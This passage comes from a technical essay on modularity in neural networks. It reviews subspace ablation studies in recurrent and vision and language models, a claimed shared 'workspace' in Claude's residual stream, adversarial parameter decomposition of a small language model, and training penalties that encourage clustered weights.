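Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, turned this idea into a test. They multiply a layer's activations *h* by a matrix *Q* and divide the result into three blocks:

*Qh* = [*z*_A, *z*_B, *z*_res]

The first two blocks are the subspaces for functions A and B, and the third, the residual, holds everything else. The test allows *Q* progressively more freedom:

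- *Reordering.* *Q* only changes the order of the units, so each block is a group of whole units.
- *Rotation.* *Q* may mix units, but it keeps all lengths and angles the same.
- *Bounded linear map.* *Q* may also stretch and skew the activations, as long as it is invertible and its condition number stays within a limit.

Each level includes the one before it, so the first level at which two functions separate indicates how the network arranges them.

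Gradient descent can't move gradually from one order of units to another, so for reordering, Saha and colleagues train a table of fractions whose rows and columns each add up to 1, then round it to the nearest true reordering. For the other levels, they write *Q* in a form that stays a rotation, or invertible, whatever values training gives its parameters.

For networks with defined tasks, Saha and colleagues train *Q* together with two linear readouts. One must produce the answers to task A from the first block alone, and the other must produce the answers to task B from the second block alone. This rewards each block for containing enough information for its own task but doesn't penalise it for containing information about the other task, so testing whether the tasks are separate requires ablation. At every time step, the researchers apply *Q*, set one block to zero, convert back with the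 inverse of *Q*, and let the network continue.

For ready-made vision and language models, the method uses pairs of inputs that share one property and differ in another. For example, two different scenes in the same painting style should be closer to each other in the style block than to other images. Retrieval tests these blocks by checking whether an input's nearest neighbours in a block share the intended property, without disabling anything.

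### Clusters that single units hide

The ablation experiments revisit a puzzle about recurrent networks, which feed their activity back into themselves at every time step. In 2019, Guangyu Robert Yang and colleagues trained such networks on 20 tasks involving memory, decisions and categories. When the units used softplus, a smooth version of the ReLU whose output is always positive, they formed clusters, and disabling a cluster impaired a set of tasks that shared some computation. Networks that used tanh, whose output ranges from −1 to 1, generally lacked such clusters.

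Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo (2024), in *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*, argued that the tanh networks do have clusters, "simply not aligned to unit axes". They found similar relationships between the activity for different tasks in both kinds of network. Their explanation is that computations that might interfere need patterns of activity at right angles to each other. Two patterns are at right angles when multiplying their activities unit by unit and adding the results gives zero. If no activity can be negative, this happens only when no unit is active in both patterns, so the computations have to use separate units. If activity can be negative, both patterns can use every unit, as *a* and *b* do above.

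Saha and colleagues tested this by ablation, using a double-dissociation index:

index = smaller intended drop − larger side effect (or 0 if this is negative)

In one of their tasks, a tanh network receives noisy evidence about the motion and colour of a stimulus at the same time, along with a signal indicating which one to report. Its accuracy is 87.2% on each. Removing the motion subspace lowers accuracy by 36.4 percentage points on motion and 3.6 on colour. Removing the colour subspace lowers it by 31.4 points on colour and 2.6 on motion. The index is therefore 0.314 − 0.036, or about 0.28. Guessing would give 50% accuracy, so if an ablation only reduces the network to guessing, the index can't exceed 0.37.

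That separation required a linear map. Reordering and rotation both scored close to zero for every size of subspace that Saha and colleagues tried.

They also trained networks on 11 of the tasks from Yang's study and compared two tasks that should have little in common. In Anti, the network must respond in the direction opposite to a stimulus, while in DM1 it must report the stronger of two stimuli.

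| How the subspaces were chosen | Softplus networks | Tanh networks |
|---|---|---|
| Whole units, grouped by the task in which they vary most | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Rotation | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Bounded linear map | 0.70 | 0.47 |

Searching for the best reordering raised the tanh score only to 0.08. About 30% of the units in the tanh networks varied at least three times as much in one task as in the other, compared with 74% in the softplus networks. But disabling the apparently specialised tanh units damaged performance on the other task so much that the index was zero.

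The ablations are good evidence that separable functions can exist in networks even when they aren't visible in single units. The exact scores deserve less weight. The 0.47 is the best result across all the subspace sizes and condition-number limits that Saha and colleagues tried, so a typical setting would probably score lower. In the softplus networks, the linear map scored below the rotation, even though every rotation is a permitted linear map. The search evidently doesn't always find the best *Q*, so a difference of 0.03 means little.

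The network also never performs Anti and DM1 at the same time. In a tanh network, two computations that use different directions can still affect each other when both are active, because the tanh applies to each unit's total input. An input of 0.5 gives an output of 0.46, but two such inputs together give 0.76 rather than 0.92, the sum of the separate outputs. The motion and colour experiment is a better test of weak interaction because both kinds of evidence arrive together. The two could be separated there, but only with the most flexible map.

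Tanh networks may also differ from the others in more than the choice of axes, so an analyst shouldn't assume that a tanh network is just a softplus network with different axes. *Single-unit activations confer inductive biases for emergent circuit solutions to cognitive tasks* compared networks on two further tasks. In networks with ReLU or sigmoid units, whose outputs are never negative, weak inputs changed the overall activity much less than strong ones did. The two effects were more similar in tanh networks.

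### Content and style, syntax and meaning

The evidence from vision and language models is weaker. For images, Saha and colleagues combined 100 scenes with 100 painting styles to make 10,000 test images, so each image shares its scene with 99 others and its style with another 99. They found each image's 99 nearest neighbours in each block and measured the share that had its style. The selectivity ratio for style is that share in the style block divided by that share in the content block, so a ratio of 1 means the style block picks out style no better than the content block does.

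For language, they tested whether a sentence's nearest neighbours were paraphrases or sentences with the same grammatical template. The last two rows show the differences they published, converted into ratios of accuracy for the single nearest neighbour.

| Model and property | Reordering | Rotation | Linear map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-Base (an image transformer), style | 1.1 | 7.2 | 16.1 |
| Swin-Base, content | 1.0 | 2.6 | 5.3 |
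| GPT-2 XL, syntax | 1.0 | 6.5 | 18.2 |
| GPT-2 XL, meaning | 1.0 | 1.9 | 4.7 |

Most of the other vision models showed a similar pattern. The exception was the ResNet family of convolutional networks, where both ratios were below 1.3 even with a linear map.

Blocks with high ratios can still mix different kinds of information. In Swin-Base, an image's nearest neighbour in the style block showed the same scene 69% as often as its nearest neighbour in the content block did. The syntax block may also rely partly on shared words. Saha and colleagues represent each sentence by averaging over its tokens, and their published examples of one template all contain "through", "their" and "when".

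According to the paper's abstract, content and style, and syntax and meaning, "dissociate under subspace ablation", but the experiments on these models use retrieval, and the discussion lists ablation as a next step. The difference matters because retrieval could find a block full of information about style that the model hardly uses. In the motion and colour networks, a standard method found a single direction that accounted for 77% of the variance in the motion evidence, yet removing that direction changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point.

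### Whether the map creates the separation

A matrix *Q* for a layer of 1,000 units has a million entries, so it might be flexible enough to produce two blocks from activity that has no block structure. Saha and colleagues ran several controls to check for this.

In the motion and colour networks, the average index was 0.26 for the learned maps and 0.01 for new maps trained on shuffled answers. Each learned map was also compared with 100 random maps that stretched the activations by the same amounts but in different directions, and the average index for these was 0.0009. In Swin-Base, maps trained on shuffled labels for content and style gave selectivity ratios close to 1.

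These results show that flexibility alone isn't enough, but the tests are fairly easy to pass. A random map is unlikely to find the right directions, and shuffled answers leave nothing real to find. A harder test would check whether the method wrongly separates two real functions that overlap.

To test this, Saha and colleagues tried to separate the exact content of a digit image from the digit's category, which is impossible because the exact content determines the category. As expected, the two blocks contained almost the same information about content. The recurrent networks provided less extreme cases. DM1 shares its comparison of two stimuli with a version that adds a delay and another that adds a distracting stimulus. Even with the most favourable settings, the index for these pairs never exceeded about 0.05.

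Together, the controls make it unlikely that the map itself produced the separation between Anti and DM1. But none of them applies the method to an untrained network, so it remains unclear whether training created the separation of content and style or whether the architecture and the images would produce some of it without training. Pochinkov and colleagues found that untrained transformers can show part of the apparent specialisation of trained ones.

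The networks whose task pairs failed to dissociate may still have modules. Driscoll and colleagues found that networks reuse the same pattern of activity for an operation that several tasks need, such as remembering a direction. Disabling one cluster of units impaired only the tasks with a delayed response. If the modules are operations like these, two tasks that share one can't dissociate, however separate the operations are. Networks nearly ten times larger still shared operations, so limited space didn't cause the sharing. Csordás and colleagues did find networks that had learned addition twice, but the two sums used different inputs and outputs, while Driscoll's tasks shared theirs.

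### What two subspaces leave out

Saha and colleagues choose both functions before they train *Q*, so an inspector has to suspect a function to find it, as with masks. If engineers suspected that the runway network relied on hangars, they could make pairs of images that differ only in the hangar, find the hangar subspace, remove it, and check whether the network still marks the runway.

The method also separates only two functions at a time. The 11 tasks form 55 pairs, and each pair has its own *Q*. The directions that separate Anti from DM1 need not separate Anti from any other task, so separating all 55 pairs wouldn't amount to dividing the network into 11 parts. Saha and colleagues leave open whether the method extends to more than two functions.

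Removing the residual from the motion and colour networks lowered accuracy on both tasks from 87% to about 72%, a loss of roughly 40% of their advantage over guessing. Both tasks therefore depend on something outside their own subspaces. Someone who examined only the motion subspace would know which activity the network needs for motion and not for colour, but would not have found a part that can do the motion task alone.

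### A workspace that many processes share

Two functions can also depend on a common channel. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, report that part of the residual stream in Anthropic's Claude models acts as such a channel. The term "global workspace" comes from a neuroscience theory in which many specialised processes in the brain work separately and exchange a small amount of information through a shared workspace.

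To find it, Gurnee and colleagues calculate how a small change in the stream at layer ℓ affects the stream at the final layer, at the same position in the text and at all later ones. They average the result over positions and 1,000 prompts:

*J*_ℓ = average of ∂*h*_final / ∂*h*_ℓ

Combining this matrix with the model's last step, which scores the tokens, gives one direction for each token in the vocabulary. For instance, activity along the "spider" direction makes the model more likely to produce that word at some point. Gurnee and colleagues use "J-space" for the patterns that can result from combining a few of these directions, typically no more than 25. The J-space accounts for at most 10% of the variance in the model's activations.

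They tested its role by exchanging one concept for another. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answers 8 when asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has. When they replaced activity along the "spider" direction with activity along the "ant" direction, the answer became 6, although neither word appears in the question or the answer. One exchange can also affect several computations. Replacing France with China in the same way changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent to the correct ones for China.

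Across 16 such questions about countries, months, animals and numbers, the exchange produced the right new answer in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 at double strength. A single direction can therefore provide input to several later computations, but those computations often use other information too. Exchanging countries worked most reliably, and exchanging number words worked poorly.

Some processing bypasses the workspace. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model a passage in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. When they asked for a famous author who wrote in the passage's language, the model named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when they asked it to continue the passage, it still wrote in Spanish.

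Many processes can share a channel and still interact weakly. If ten processes can each affect the other nine directly, an inspector has 90 possible influences to consider. If they interact only through a shared store, such as Parnas's Line Storage, there are ten connections into the store and ten out of it. A small workspace with readable contents could simplify a language model in the same way. It would also resemble Simon's long-run case, in which parts depend on each other only through a few summary quantities. An error in the workspace could still reach all its users at once, like the oil shortage in the gearbox.

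The saving depends on the processes having no other way to affect each other, which the experiments don't establish. The Spanish passage shows that information also travels outside the J-space, and every later layer has access to the rest of the stream. There is no record of which computations use a given direction, so an inspector would have to find them one by one. Gurnee and colleagues also say that the model has no obviously separable input processors of the kind the theory describes in the brain. They have found part of a channel whose contents people can often read, but not separate modules that communicate through it.

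A shared workspace would also complicate tests like those of Saha and colleagues. Removing it would impair any two functions that use it, so a search for two separate subspaces would tend to leave it in the residual. The functions could then fail to dissociate even if their own computations were separate. To distinguish this case from one where those computations overlap, an analyst would need to know which weights put information into the workspace and which use it. Activations alone don't show this, which is one reason some researchers try to split the weights into parameter components.

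## Splitting a network's parameters into components

Parameter decomposition writes a network's weights as a sum of parameter components, each meant to implement one mechanism. If a weight has the value 3 because one mechanism needs 2 and another needs 1, one component can contribute 2 and another 1. The masks that Csordás and colleagues trained cannot separate the two contributions, because they can only keep a weight or remove it.

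Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, applied a form of parameter decomposition called adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD) to a whole language model. VPD builds on two earlier methods. The first, attribution-based parameter decomposition, is described in *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025). It searches for components that add up to the network's weights, while keeping the description of the components used on each input as short as possible. The second, stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD), reduced the compute needed for the search and tested components by removing random amounts of them. Goodfire's *Towards Scalable Parameter Decomposition* compares SPD to Jenga, in which players remove blocks from a tower without making it fall.

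### A matrix as a sum of simple pieces

A layer multiplies its inputs by one or more matrices, which are tables of weights. VPD splits each matrix into pieces of rank one. A rank-one matrix is a column of numbers multiplied by a row. It measures the input along one direction, given by the row, and adds a multiple of the column to the output. For example:

```
| 3  1 |     | 2  2 |     |  1  -1 |
| 1  3 |  =  | 2  2 |  +  | -1   1 |
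```

The first piece adds the two inputs and sends twice the sum to both outputs. The second piece subtracts input two from input one, then adds the difference to one output and subtracts it from the other. If the inputs are 5 and 5, the second piece contributes zero and the first produces the correct outputs, 20 and 20, by itself. If the inputs are 5 and −5, the first piece contributes zero and the second produces 10 and −10.

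Removing any single weight changes the network's output for both pairs of inputs. Removing the top-right weight, for instance, changes the first output from 20 to 15 for one pair and from 10 to 15 for the other. A mask over individual weights would therefore keep all four weights for both pairs.

The same matrix could instead be split into its left and right columns, but then both pairs of inputs would need both pieces. The column split would be better if the network received only inputs such as (5, 0) and (0, 5), because each would need only one piece. The best split depends on the inputs the network receives as well as its weights, so VPD uses both.

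A matrix can have more pieces than its input has dimensions, which allows for superposition. Suppose a matrix has a two-dimensional input and one output for each of three features, whose input directions are 120 degrees apart. Each feature has its own piece, and a ReLU follows the matrix. When only one feature is present, at strength 1, its output is 1 and the other two are −0.5, which the ReLU turns into zero. Removing all or part of the other two pieces then doesn't change the ReLU's output.

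### Four aims and five penalties

Bushnaq and colleagues train the pieces to meet four aims, using five penalties.

| Aim | What training penalises |
|---|---|
| The pieces add up to the network's weights | The squared difference between their sum and the weights |
| Each input needs few pieces | The importance of the pieces at each token position |
| Unneeded pieces are removable in any combination | Changes in the output after random removals, and after the most damaging removals that a search can find |
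| Each piece is simple | Importance at many positions, at a rate that rises with the total |

Any difference that remains between the weights and the sum of the pieces becomes an extra piece, which must always be removable.

A second network uses the model's activations to estimate which components an input needs, giving each component an importance *g* between 0 and 1 at each token position. The penalty is the sum of *g*ᵖ over all components, with *p* falling from 2 to 0.4 during training. By the end, an importance of 0.5 adds 0.76 to the penalty, compared with 1 for full importance, so reducing a component's importance from 1 to 0 lowers the penalty much more than reducing it to 0.5.

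The importance limits how much of a piece the procedure may remove. It multiplies each piece by

*m* = *g* + (1 − *g*)*r*

where *r* can be anything from 0 to 1. A piece with an importance of 1 always stays whole, while a piece with an importance of 0 may be absent, whole or anything in between. There are far too many combinations to try, so training uses some random values of *r* and some that gradient ascent has chosen to do as much damage as possible. The second kind makes the method adversarial.

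Removing all the unneeded pieces together would be a weaker test. If two pieces contribute 5 and −5 to the same sum, removing both leaves the sum unchanged, but removing either one alone changes it by 5, so both count as needed under the stricter test. Even a lookup table would pass the weaker test, with a separate piece invented for each training input to reproduce the right answer for that input. An inspector would learn nothing from such pieces about how the network works. They fail the stricter test because pieces invented for other inputs may also be present and would spoil the answer. Bushnaq and colleagues think it very unlikely that masks like those of Csordás and colleagues would pass the stricter test.

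If the pieces pass, an analyst can combine explanations. The pieces needed for one input, together with those needed for another, should still give the right output for both inputs.

Rank one already limits a piece's complexity, but two rank-one pieces can sometimes merge into another rank-one piece. For example, one piece might carry the first input to an output, and another the second input to the same output. If the two inputs are never active together, merging the pieces doesn't increase the total importance. The last penalty therefore multiplies a piece's importance by log₂(1 + its total importance over a batch). A merged piece needed at 1,000 positions adds about 9,970 to the penalty, while two pieces needed at 500 positions each add about 8,970 together, so training favours keeping them separate.

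### The test on a small language model

The test model is a transformer with four layers and 67 million parameters, about 28 million of them outside the table that represents tokens as vectors. Bushnaq and colleagues trained it on text from a large collection called The Pile, then split the 24 matrices in its attention and MLP layers into pieces. They allowed up to 38,912 pieces, of which about 10,000 were used. An average token position needed 205 of these, or about 2%. Those 205 pieces contain between about 300,000 and 800,000 numbers, depending on which matrices they come from, which is far fewer than the full set of weights but still far too many to read.

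Further runs allowed between half and four times as many pieces. The number in use, counted slightly differently, stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, so it was not simply a result of the number allowed.

The researchers measured how well the pieces reproduce the model using cross-entropy, the average of −ln *q*, where *q* is the probability given to the token that comes next. Lower is better, and the original model's 2.71 is equivalent to giving the right token a probability of about 6.7% every time. They also reported the pretraining compute recovered, which is the percentage of its training the original had completed when it reached the same cross-entropy as the reconstruction. The original trained for 100,000 steps, so 12% means that a reconstruction predicts text about as well as the original did after 12,000 steps.

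| Version of the model | Cross-entropy | Pretraining compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces | 2.72 | 82% |
| Random removals of unneeded pieces | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only pieces with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only pieces with importance above 0.1 | 2.95 | 11% |
| Every piece multiplied by its importance | 2.99 | 9% |
| Only pieces with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

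The percentages fall faster than the scores worsen because the network improves quickly early in training and slowly later. The last 18% of training improved the original network's cross-entropy by only about 0.01.

Completely removing all the pieces that VPD labels unneeded does more damage than removing a random amount of each, which leaves about half of each piece in place on average. Together, these pieces must therefore contribute something.

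The adversarial test shows this more clearly. It measures divergence from the original network as the average of ln(*p*/*q*) across tokens, weighted by *p*, where *p* and *q* are a token's probabilities before and after the removals. A divergence of 0 means the probabilities are identical.

| Steps in the search for damaging removals | Divergence |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
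| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

A model that gave all 50,277 tokens in the vocabulary the same probability would have a divergence of at most ln 50,277, or about 10.8. After 160 steps, the search had made the model much worse than guessing uniformly, even though each piece's importance limited how much of it the search could remove.

Bushnaq and colleagues argue that requiring complete resistance to such a search would be too strict. In superposition, each inactive mechanism adds a little noise. This noise mostly cancels, but a search can remove just the negative contributions, so the positive ones add up. An analyst would be very unlikely to remove that particular set by accident.

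This explains some of the failure but probably not all of it. The researchers made the search use the same removals for all 128 passages in a batch so that it would find systematic faults rather than exploit the noise in one passage. They say they don't know how much resistance is enough, and suspect a better decomposition could have substantially more.

### Comparison with transcoders

A transcoder is a substitute for an MLP layer, trained to produce the same output as the original layer from the same input. It is usually much wider than the original, but only a few of its units are active at a time, which can make them easier to interpret. A cross-layer transcoder also contributes to later layers. Both kinds are new networks, so they may compute the same output differently from the original, whereas VPD's components are parts of the original weights.

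Bushnaq and colleagues replaced all four MLP layers at once and measured how much the cross-entropy rose. For a given number of active pieces or units, it rose less with VPD than with either kind of transcoder, under three ways of counting. But the comparison favoured VPD because VPD trains on the model's final output, while transcoders normally train on each layer's output.

The researchers therefore trained more transcoders on the final output. Depending on the run, each transcoder received either the original model's activations or activations that already contained the errors of earlier transcoders. The table shows how much cross-entropy rose when they tested the replacements under both conditions.

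| Replacement | Tested on original activations | Tested on activations with earlier errors |
|---|---|---|
| Transcoders trained on original activations | 0.18 at best | 2.9 to 3.5 |
| Transcoders trained on activations with earlier errors | 1.6 to 2.2 | 0.32 at best |
| VPD | 0.32 to 0.42 | 0.32 to 0.42 |

The best transcoders matched or beat VPD under the conditions they were trained in, but failed badly under the other. Those trained with errors from earlier transcoders had learned to compensate for those errors and so depended on them, which violates the requirement that a part behave in the whole much as it does alone. VPD's best score is worse, but its steadier results are an advantage for inspection.

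The parts that transcoders found also depended on the transcoder's size. When a small per-layer transcoder was compared with one eight times larger, 57% of the small one's units had more than one close match in the large one, which suggests that the large one had split them. In the same comparison between the smallest and largest VPD runs, the figure was 2.7%.

### How the model chooses a pronoun

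Given "The princess lost", the model predicts "her" with a probability of 0.586. To find out how, Bushnaq and colleagues adjusted the importances again, this time to reproduce only that prediction. When they tested the result only by keeping the important pieces, six were enough. These six formed two pathways. In one, pieces in the first layer's MLP respond to "princess", and attention in the last layer carries the information that the subject is female to the position of "lost". In the other, pieces in the third layer's MLP respond to the verb and make a pronoun more likely.

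This explanation is easy to understand but seriously incomplete. With only the six pieces in place, the probability of "her" rose to 0.895, well above the original network's. But when the researchers searched for damaging removals among the other pieces that the original analysis had marked as active on the prompt, the probability fell below 0.0005. When they included such removals in the adjustment, it kept 150 pieces instead of six, and the probability after the same kind of search was 0.443.

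The researchers suggest that the six pieces can produce "her" but don't suppress pathways that would produce other words. Someone who examined only those six could explain how the network can produce "her" without knowing what prevents a different answer. The same problem may affect many earlier studies that used masking to find small circuits, because few of them searched for the most damaging removals.

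Bushnaq and colleagues also edited a piece in the third layer's MLP by hand. The model needs this piece mainly after the first character of an emoticon. They changed its output direction so that the model would complete emoticons with "o", for a surprised face. The edit worked, but it also altered predictions elsewhere. A small added matrix trained on 947 examples produced the same result with fewer side effects. The researchers had picked the task because few pieces seemed to be involved, so the edit shows only that someone can sometimes use a piece's apparent function to change the model.

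### Few pieces at a time, but how independent?

When a network uses only 205 of its 10,000 components at a time, an inspector might have to consider about 21,000 pairwise interactions instead of about 50 million. But those 205 components may still interact strongly, and near-decomposability requires weak interactions.

Suppose two pieces each contribute 3 to a ReLU unit with a bias of −4. Either one alone gives 3 − 4 = −1, which the ReLU turns into zero, while both together give 2. VPD would correctly mark both as needed, and the network might need no others for that input. But an inspector who studied each piece without the other would conclude that it did nothing.

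None of the five penalties directly discourages this arrangement. The removal tests always leave pieces with an importance of 1 intact, so they can't show how those pieces depend on each other. They test whether the needed pieces can work without the unneeded ones, which is a useful kind of independence but different from Simon's. Bushnaq and colleagues call a network modular if it has distinct parts that do different things on different inputs, and the two pieces above could belong to such a network and still be inseparable.

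In an appendix to the paper, the researchers scored the interaction between each pair of pieces that feed the same MLP layer. The score is the overlap in the units the pieces connect to, multiplied by the overlap in when they are important and strongly active, and scaled so that a piece's interaction with itself is 1. For example, if piece A has weights of 2 and 1 to two units and piece B has weights of 0 and 1, the first overlap is (2 × 0 + 1 × 1)/(2² + 1²) = 0.2. If B is as active as A at a tenth of the positions where A is active, and inactive at the rest, the second overlap is 0.1 and the score is 0.02.

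In the first layer, most scores were much smaller than 1. Many of the large scores were between pieces that a separate clustering step had put in the same component, or involved a few pieces that interacted with almost everything. This roughly matches a nearly decomposable system with some shared parts. The researchers argue that training should favour this pattern, because a network that uses one MLP layer both to recall where the Eiffel Tower is and to add months would make mistakes if the two calculations interfered.

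The researchers describe the measure as crude, however, and it doesn't show how much an interaction affects the model's output. Small scores can also add up, so the total for each piece matters more than the typical score. The second layer had an especially large number of interactions, which the researchers think may mean VPD split it badly.

A more direct test is to remove pieces separately and then together, which another of the paper's examples allows. After "< u , v", the model predicts a closing ">" with a probability of 0.547. Removing one piece lowers this to 0.158, and removing another instead lowers it to 0.243, which divides the odds of ">" by 6.4 and 3.8 respectively. If the two pieces contributed independently to the score for ">", removing both would divide the odds by about 24 and leave a probability of 0.048. The measured probability was 0.046, so the two pieces seem to act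 almost independently on this prompt, even though one is in the third layer and the other in the fourth.

The results for whole MLP layers are less encouraging. With VPD, cross-entropy rose by 0.32 to 0.42 when the researchers replaced only one MLP layer at a time, about as much as when they replaced all four. If removals in different layers had independent effects, replacing all four should have raised it roughly four times as much as replacing one, or by at least 1.3. The similar increases suggest that removals in one layer partly cancel the effects of removals in another. The researchers rightly present this similarity as a sign of stability, but it doesn't look like the result of weak interaction between layers.

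Some pieces are also in use almost all the time. Two pieces in the second layer together direct attention to recent tokens, and they are important at 97% and nearly 100% of positions. They help move many kinds of information, so an inspector can't assign them to one function. Simon had the same difficulty with household consumption in his account of the economy.

Even a complete list of which pieces influence which would not be enough to predict the model's behaviour. Bushnaq and colleagues point out that nobody could calculate the model's output using only a diagram like those they drew for the pronoun and the bracket. Such a diagram shows how strongly one piece affects another on a particular prompt, but not how the effect would change with a different input.

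### Whether the network has these parts

Bushnaq and colleagues describe components that meet all four aims as strong candidates for a network's true mechanisms. In a footnote, they add that this assumes such mechanisms "can be said to exist in non-toy networks". Their earlier methods recovered known mechanisms in toy models, but nobody has a list of a trained language model's true mechanisms to compare the components with.

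One partial check is to repeat the decomposition from a different random start. The researchers matched each piece with the most similar piece from another run and scored their similarity, with 1 meaning identical in direction. The average was 0.28, which is well short of a match, though untrained pieces scored only 0.01. Transcoders trained in the usual way scored 0.81, and the cross-layer kind scored 0.61. The researchers suggest that a network may have many equally good decompositions. If so, two inspectors could give different but equally accurate accounts of the same model, and neither could treat their list of pieces as a fixed parts list like the wind-turbine gearbox's.

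VPD has an advantage over masks and subspaces because nobody has to choose a function before looking for the parts that perform it. In principle, it could reveal that the runway network uses hangars even if no engineer had suspected this. But if every image contains both a runway and a hangar, a single part that responds to the combination may give a lower training loss than two separate parts, and training would then not favour separating them.

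The pieces also come without the record of purpose that requirements traceability provides. A language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, wrote a short label for each of 10,000 pieces after seeing up to 30 examples of text where the piece was important. The researchers found that some labels missed part of what a piece did, and one label mentions only a "lack of clear pattern".

### Larger models

A May 2026 post, reproduced on the podcast LessWrong (Curated & Popular) (2026), calls the approach "more-or-less ready to be applied at scale to models people care about". The paper, however, lists larger models as future work. It mentions one earlier application of SPD to GPT-2 small, which is somewhat larger than the test model, but that work split only one layer.

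The decomposition already fails when the search for damaging removals runs long enough, and the researchers expect deeper models to need more search steps during training. The published dimensions of the network that predicts importance imply about 540 million weights, eight times as many as the model it helps to explain, and the researchers expect that it will have to grow for larger models. Nobody has decomposed this network, yet an inspector who uses its predictions to decide which pieces to ignore has to rely on it.

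## Training networks to have modules

Clustering, masking, rotation and parameter decomposition all start from a finished network, whose training did not particularly favour separable parts. Engineers can try to encourage such parts by changing the starting weights, the loss or the architecture. Simulated evolution produced modules when connections were penalised, and gradient descent can operate under similar pressures. However, these pressures may change how the weights are arranged without changing how the computation is divided within the network.

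### Penalising links between groups

Filan and colleagues tried two ways of making networks more clusterable. One adds a penalty based on the eigenvalues that spectral clustering uses. In the heat analogy, these are the rates at which the slowest temperature patterns fade. The sum of the *k* smallest eigenvalues can't exceed the n-cut of any division into *k* groups. In the building with four rooms, the two smallest are 0 and about 0.02, and their sum equals the n-cut of the best division into two groups. Eigenvalues change smoothly with the weights, so gradient descent can reduce them. The penalty weakens links between units whose temperatures differ greatly in a slow pattern, and can strengthen links between units whose temperatures are similar.

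The other method, clustered initialisation, assigns units to groups before training and sets the starting weights to favour links within each group. Training can then build on this division.

In fully connected networks, these methods increased clusterability with little loss of accuracy. But both are designed to increase clusterability directly, so a better score doesn't show that the groups perform separate functions.

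Golechha, Cope and Schoots (2024), in *Training Neural Networks for Modularity Aids Interpretability*, used a simpler measure. They divide the units on both sides of a layer of weights into groups, and calculate the share of the weight that stays inside them. A later version of the work, *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks*, squares the weights first:

*C* = (sum of squared weights inside groups) / (sum of all squared weights)

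Training then minimises *L* − λ*C*, where *L* is the ordinary loss, *C* is the share of the total squared weight that lies inside groups, and λ sets how strongly training favours a high *C*. If half the weights are inside groups and have size 3, and the other half run between groups and have size 1, *C* is 9/(9 + 1) = 0.9. The preprint's formula, as printed, adds the weights with their signs instead of squaring them, so weights of 5 and −5 between two groups would cancel and the groups would look unconnected.

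Ordinary networks scored badly on *C*. The researchers divided a layer of a network trained on CIFAR-10 photographs into two groups, and the best division they found had a *C* of 0.6, compared with 0.5 for a random one. Results were similar for the language model Pythia-70m.

With the penalty, a small convolutional network reached a clusterability of 0.99 and performed about as well as before. Golechha and colleagues tested its four groups by switching off one at a time, and by switching off all but one. Some groups could recognise a class on their own, and the network failed on that class when they were switched off. In their preprint, they concluded that the groups had specialised.

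### A missing control

The preprint did not report the same test on an ordinary network. *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity* did, and found that groups in an ordinary network also specialised in particular classes. This can easily happen by chance. If recognising trucks depends mainly on five units, and three of them happen to be in the same group, that group will look like a truck detector. The penalty had separated the weights, but the groups were no more specialised than groups in a network trained without it.

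Language models gave little more evidence of specialisation. After fine-tuning GPT-2 with the penalty, the researchers kept only one of the four groups in a layer active. For 80% of the samples, no group could predict the answer alone, which was much worse than without the penalty. This test is strict, because a module that does one step of a task shouldn't be able to finish the task alone. Parnas's Alphabetizer, for example, can't print an index. The penalty did make the groups less interchangeable. Where single groups could predict the answer, usually only one or two of the four could, whereas without the penalty three or four could for a large share of the samples. But this doesn't show that each group had its own kind of task. In Gemma, fine-tuned on chemistry questions, hardly any group specialised in a type of question, with or without the penalty.

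A one-layer transformer still solved modular addition perfectly with every component fully separated, but Gemma performed worse with the penalty than without it.

The penalty made circuits smaller. The researchers repeatedly removed connections that a class didn't need and counted what was left. On CIFAR-10, the circuits in the ordinary network had 61% more weights on average than those in the network trained with the penalty, with a range from 33% to 90%. On handwritten digits, they had about 38% more on average.

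The researchers argue that the penalty must have reorganised the circuits, because only 1,024 of the network's 271,424 weights run between groups, too few to explain the difference in circuit size. (A 64-by-64 layer in four equal groups, like the one in the preprint, would have 3,072 such weights.) This argument is weak because the circuits are also tiny. In the preprint's charts, each is at most about 1% of the network, or some 2,700 weights, so weights between groups could have made up a large part of them. Smaller circuits still give an inspector less to read, whatever the cause.

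Rossigneux and Haroun (2026), in *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules*, tested the penalty independently on a small image network with 100 classes. They say it damages accuracy, but in their figures accuracy fell from 58.8% to 57.7% on ImageNet photographs and rose from 47.8% to 49.0% on CIFAR-100, where results varied by one or two points between runs.

They also assigned each class to the group that responded most strongly to it. They then removed each group in turn and compared the damage to its own classes with the damage to other classes. The table includes their own method, sparse competitive modules (SCM), which activates only one group for each image.

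| Layer | Training | Accuracy lost on own classes (points) | Accuracy lost on other classes (points) | Effective number of groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second | Ordinary | 32.2 | 21.6 | 3.4 |
| Second | Clusterability penalty | 37.4 | 15.5 | 2.5 |
| Second | SCM | 22.4 | 11.4 | 4.0 |
| Third | Ordinary | 19.9 | 13.1 | 3.3 |
| Third | Clusterability penalty | 24.5 | 10.6 | 1.7 |
| Third | SCM | 27.3 | 9.2 | 4.0 |

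The last column is 4 if the four groups have equal numbers of classes, and close to 1 if one group has nearly all of them.

These results favour the clusterability penalty more than Rossigneux and Haroun's summary suggests. In both layers, the gap between the two kinds of damage was about twice as large with the penalty as without it. In the second layer, SCM's gap was half the penalty's and barely larger than an ordinary network's. But the penalty also left the classes very unevenly divided among the groups, and a group that responds most strongly to the majority of classes is hardly specialised.

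### Few links can carry a lot

A designer can also fix the number of connections between groups in advance. Béna and Goodman studied how few connections it takes to separate two functions. In an early version of this work, *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, they built networks from two groups of 100 units, with all units connected within each group. Each group received an image of a different handwritten digit. The network had to output one digit if both were odd or both even, and the other otherwise.

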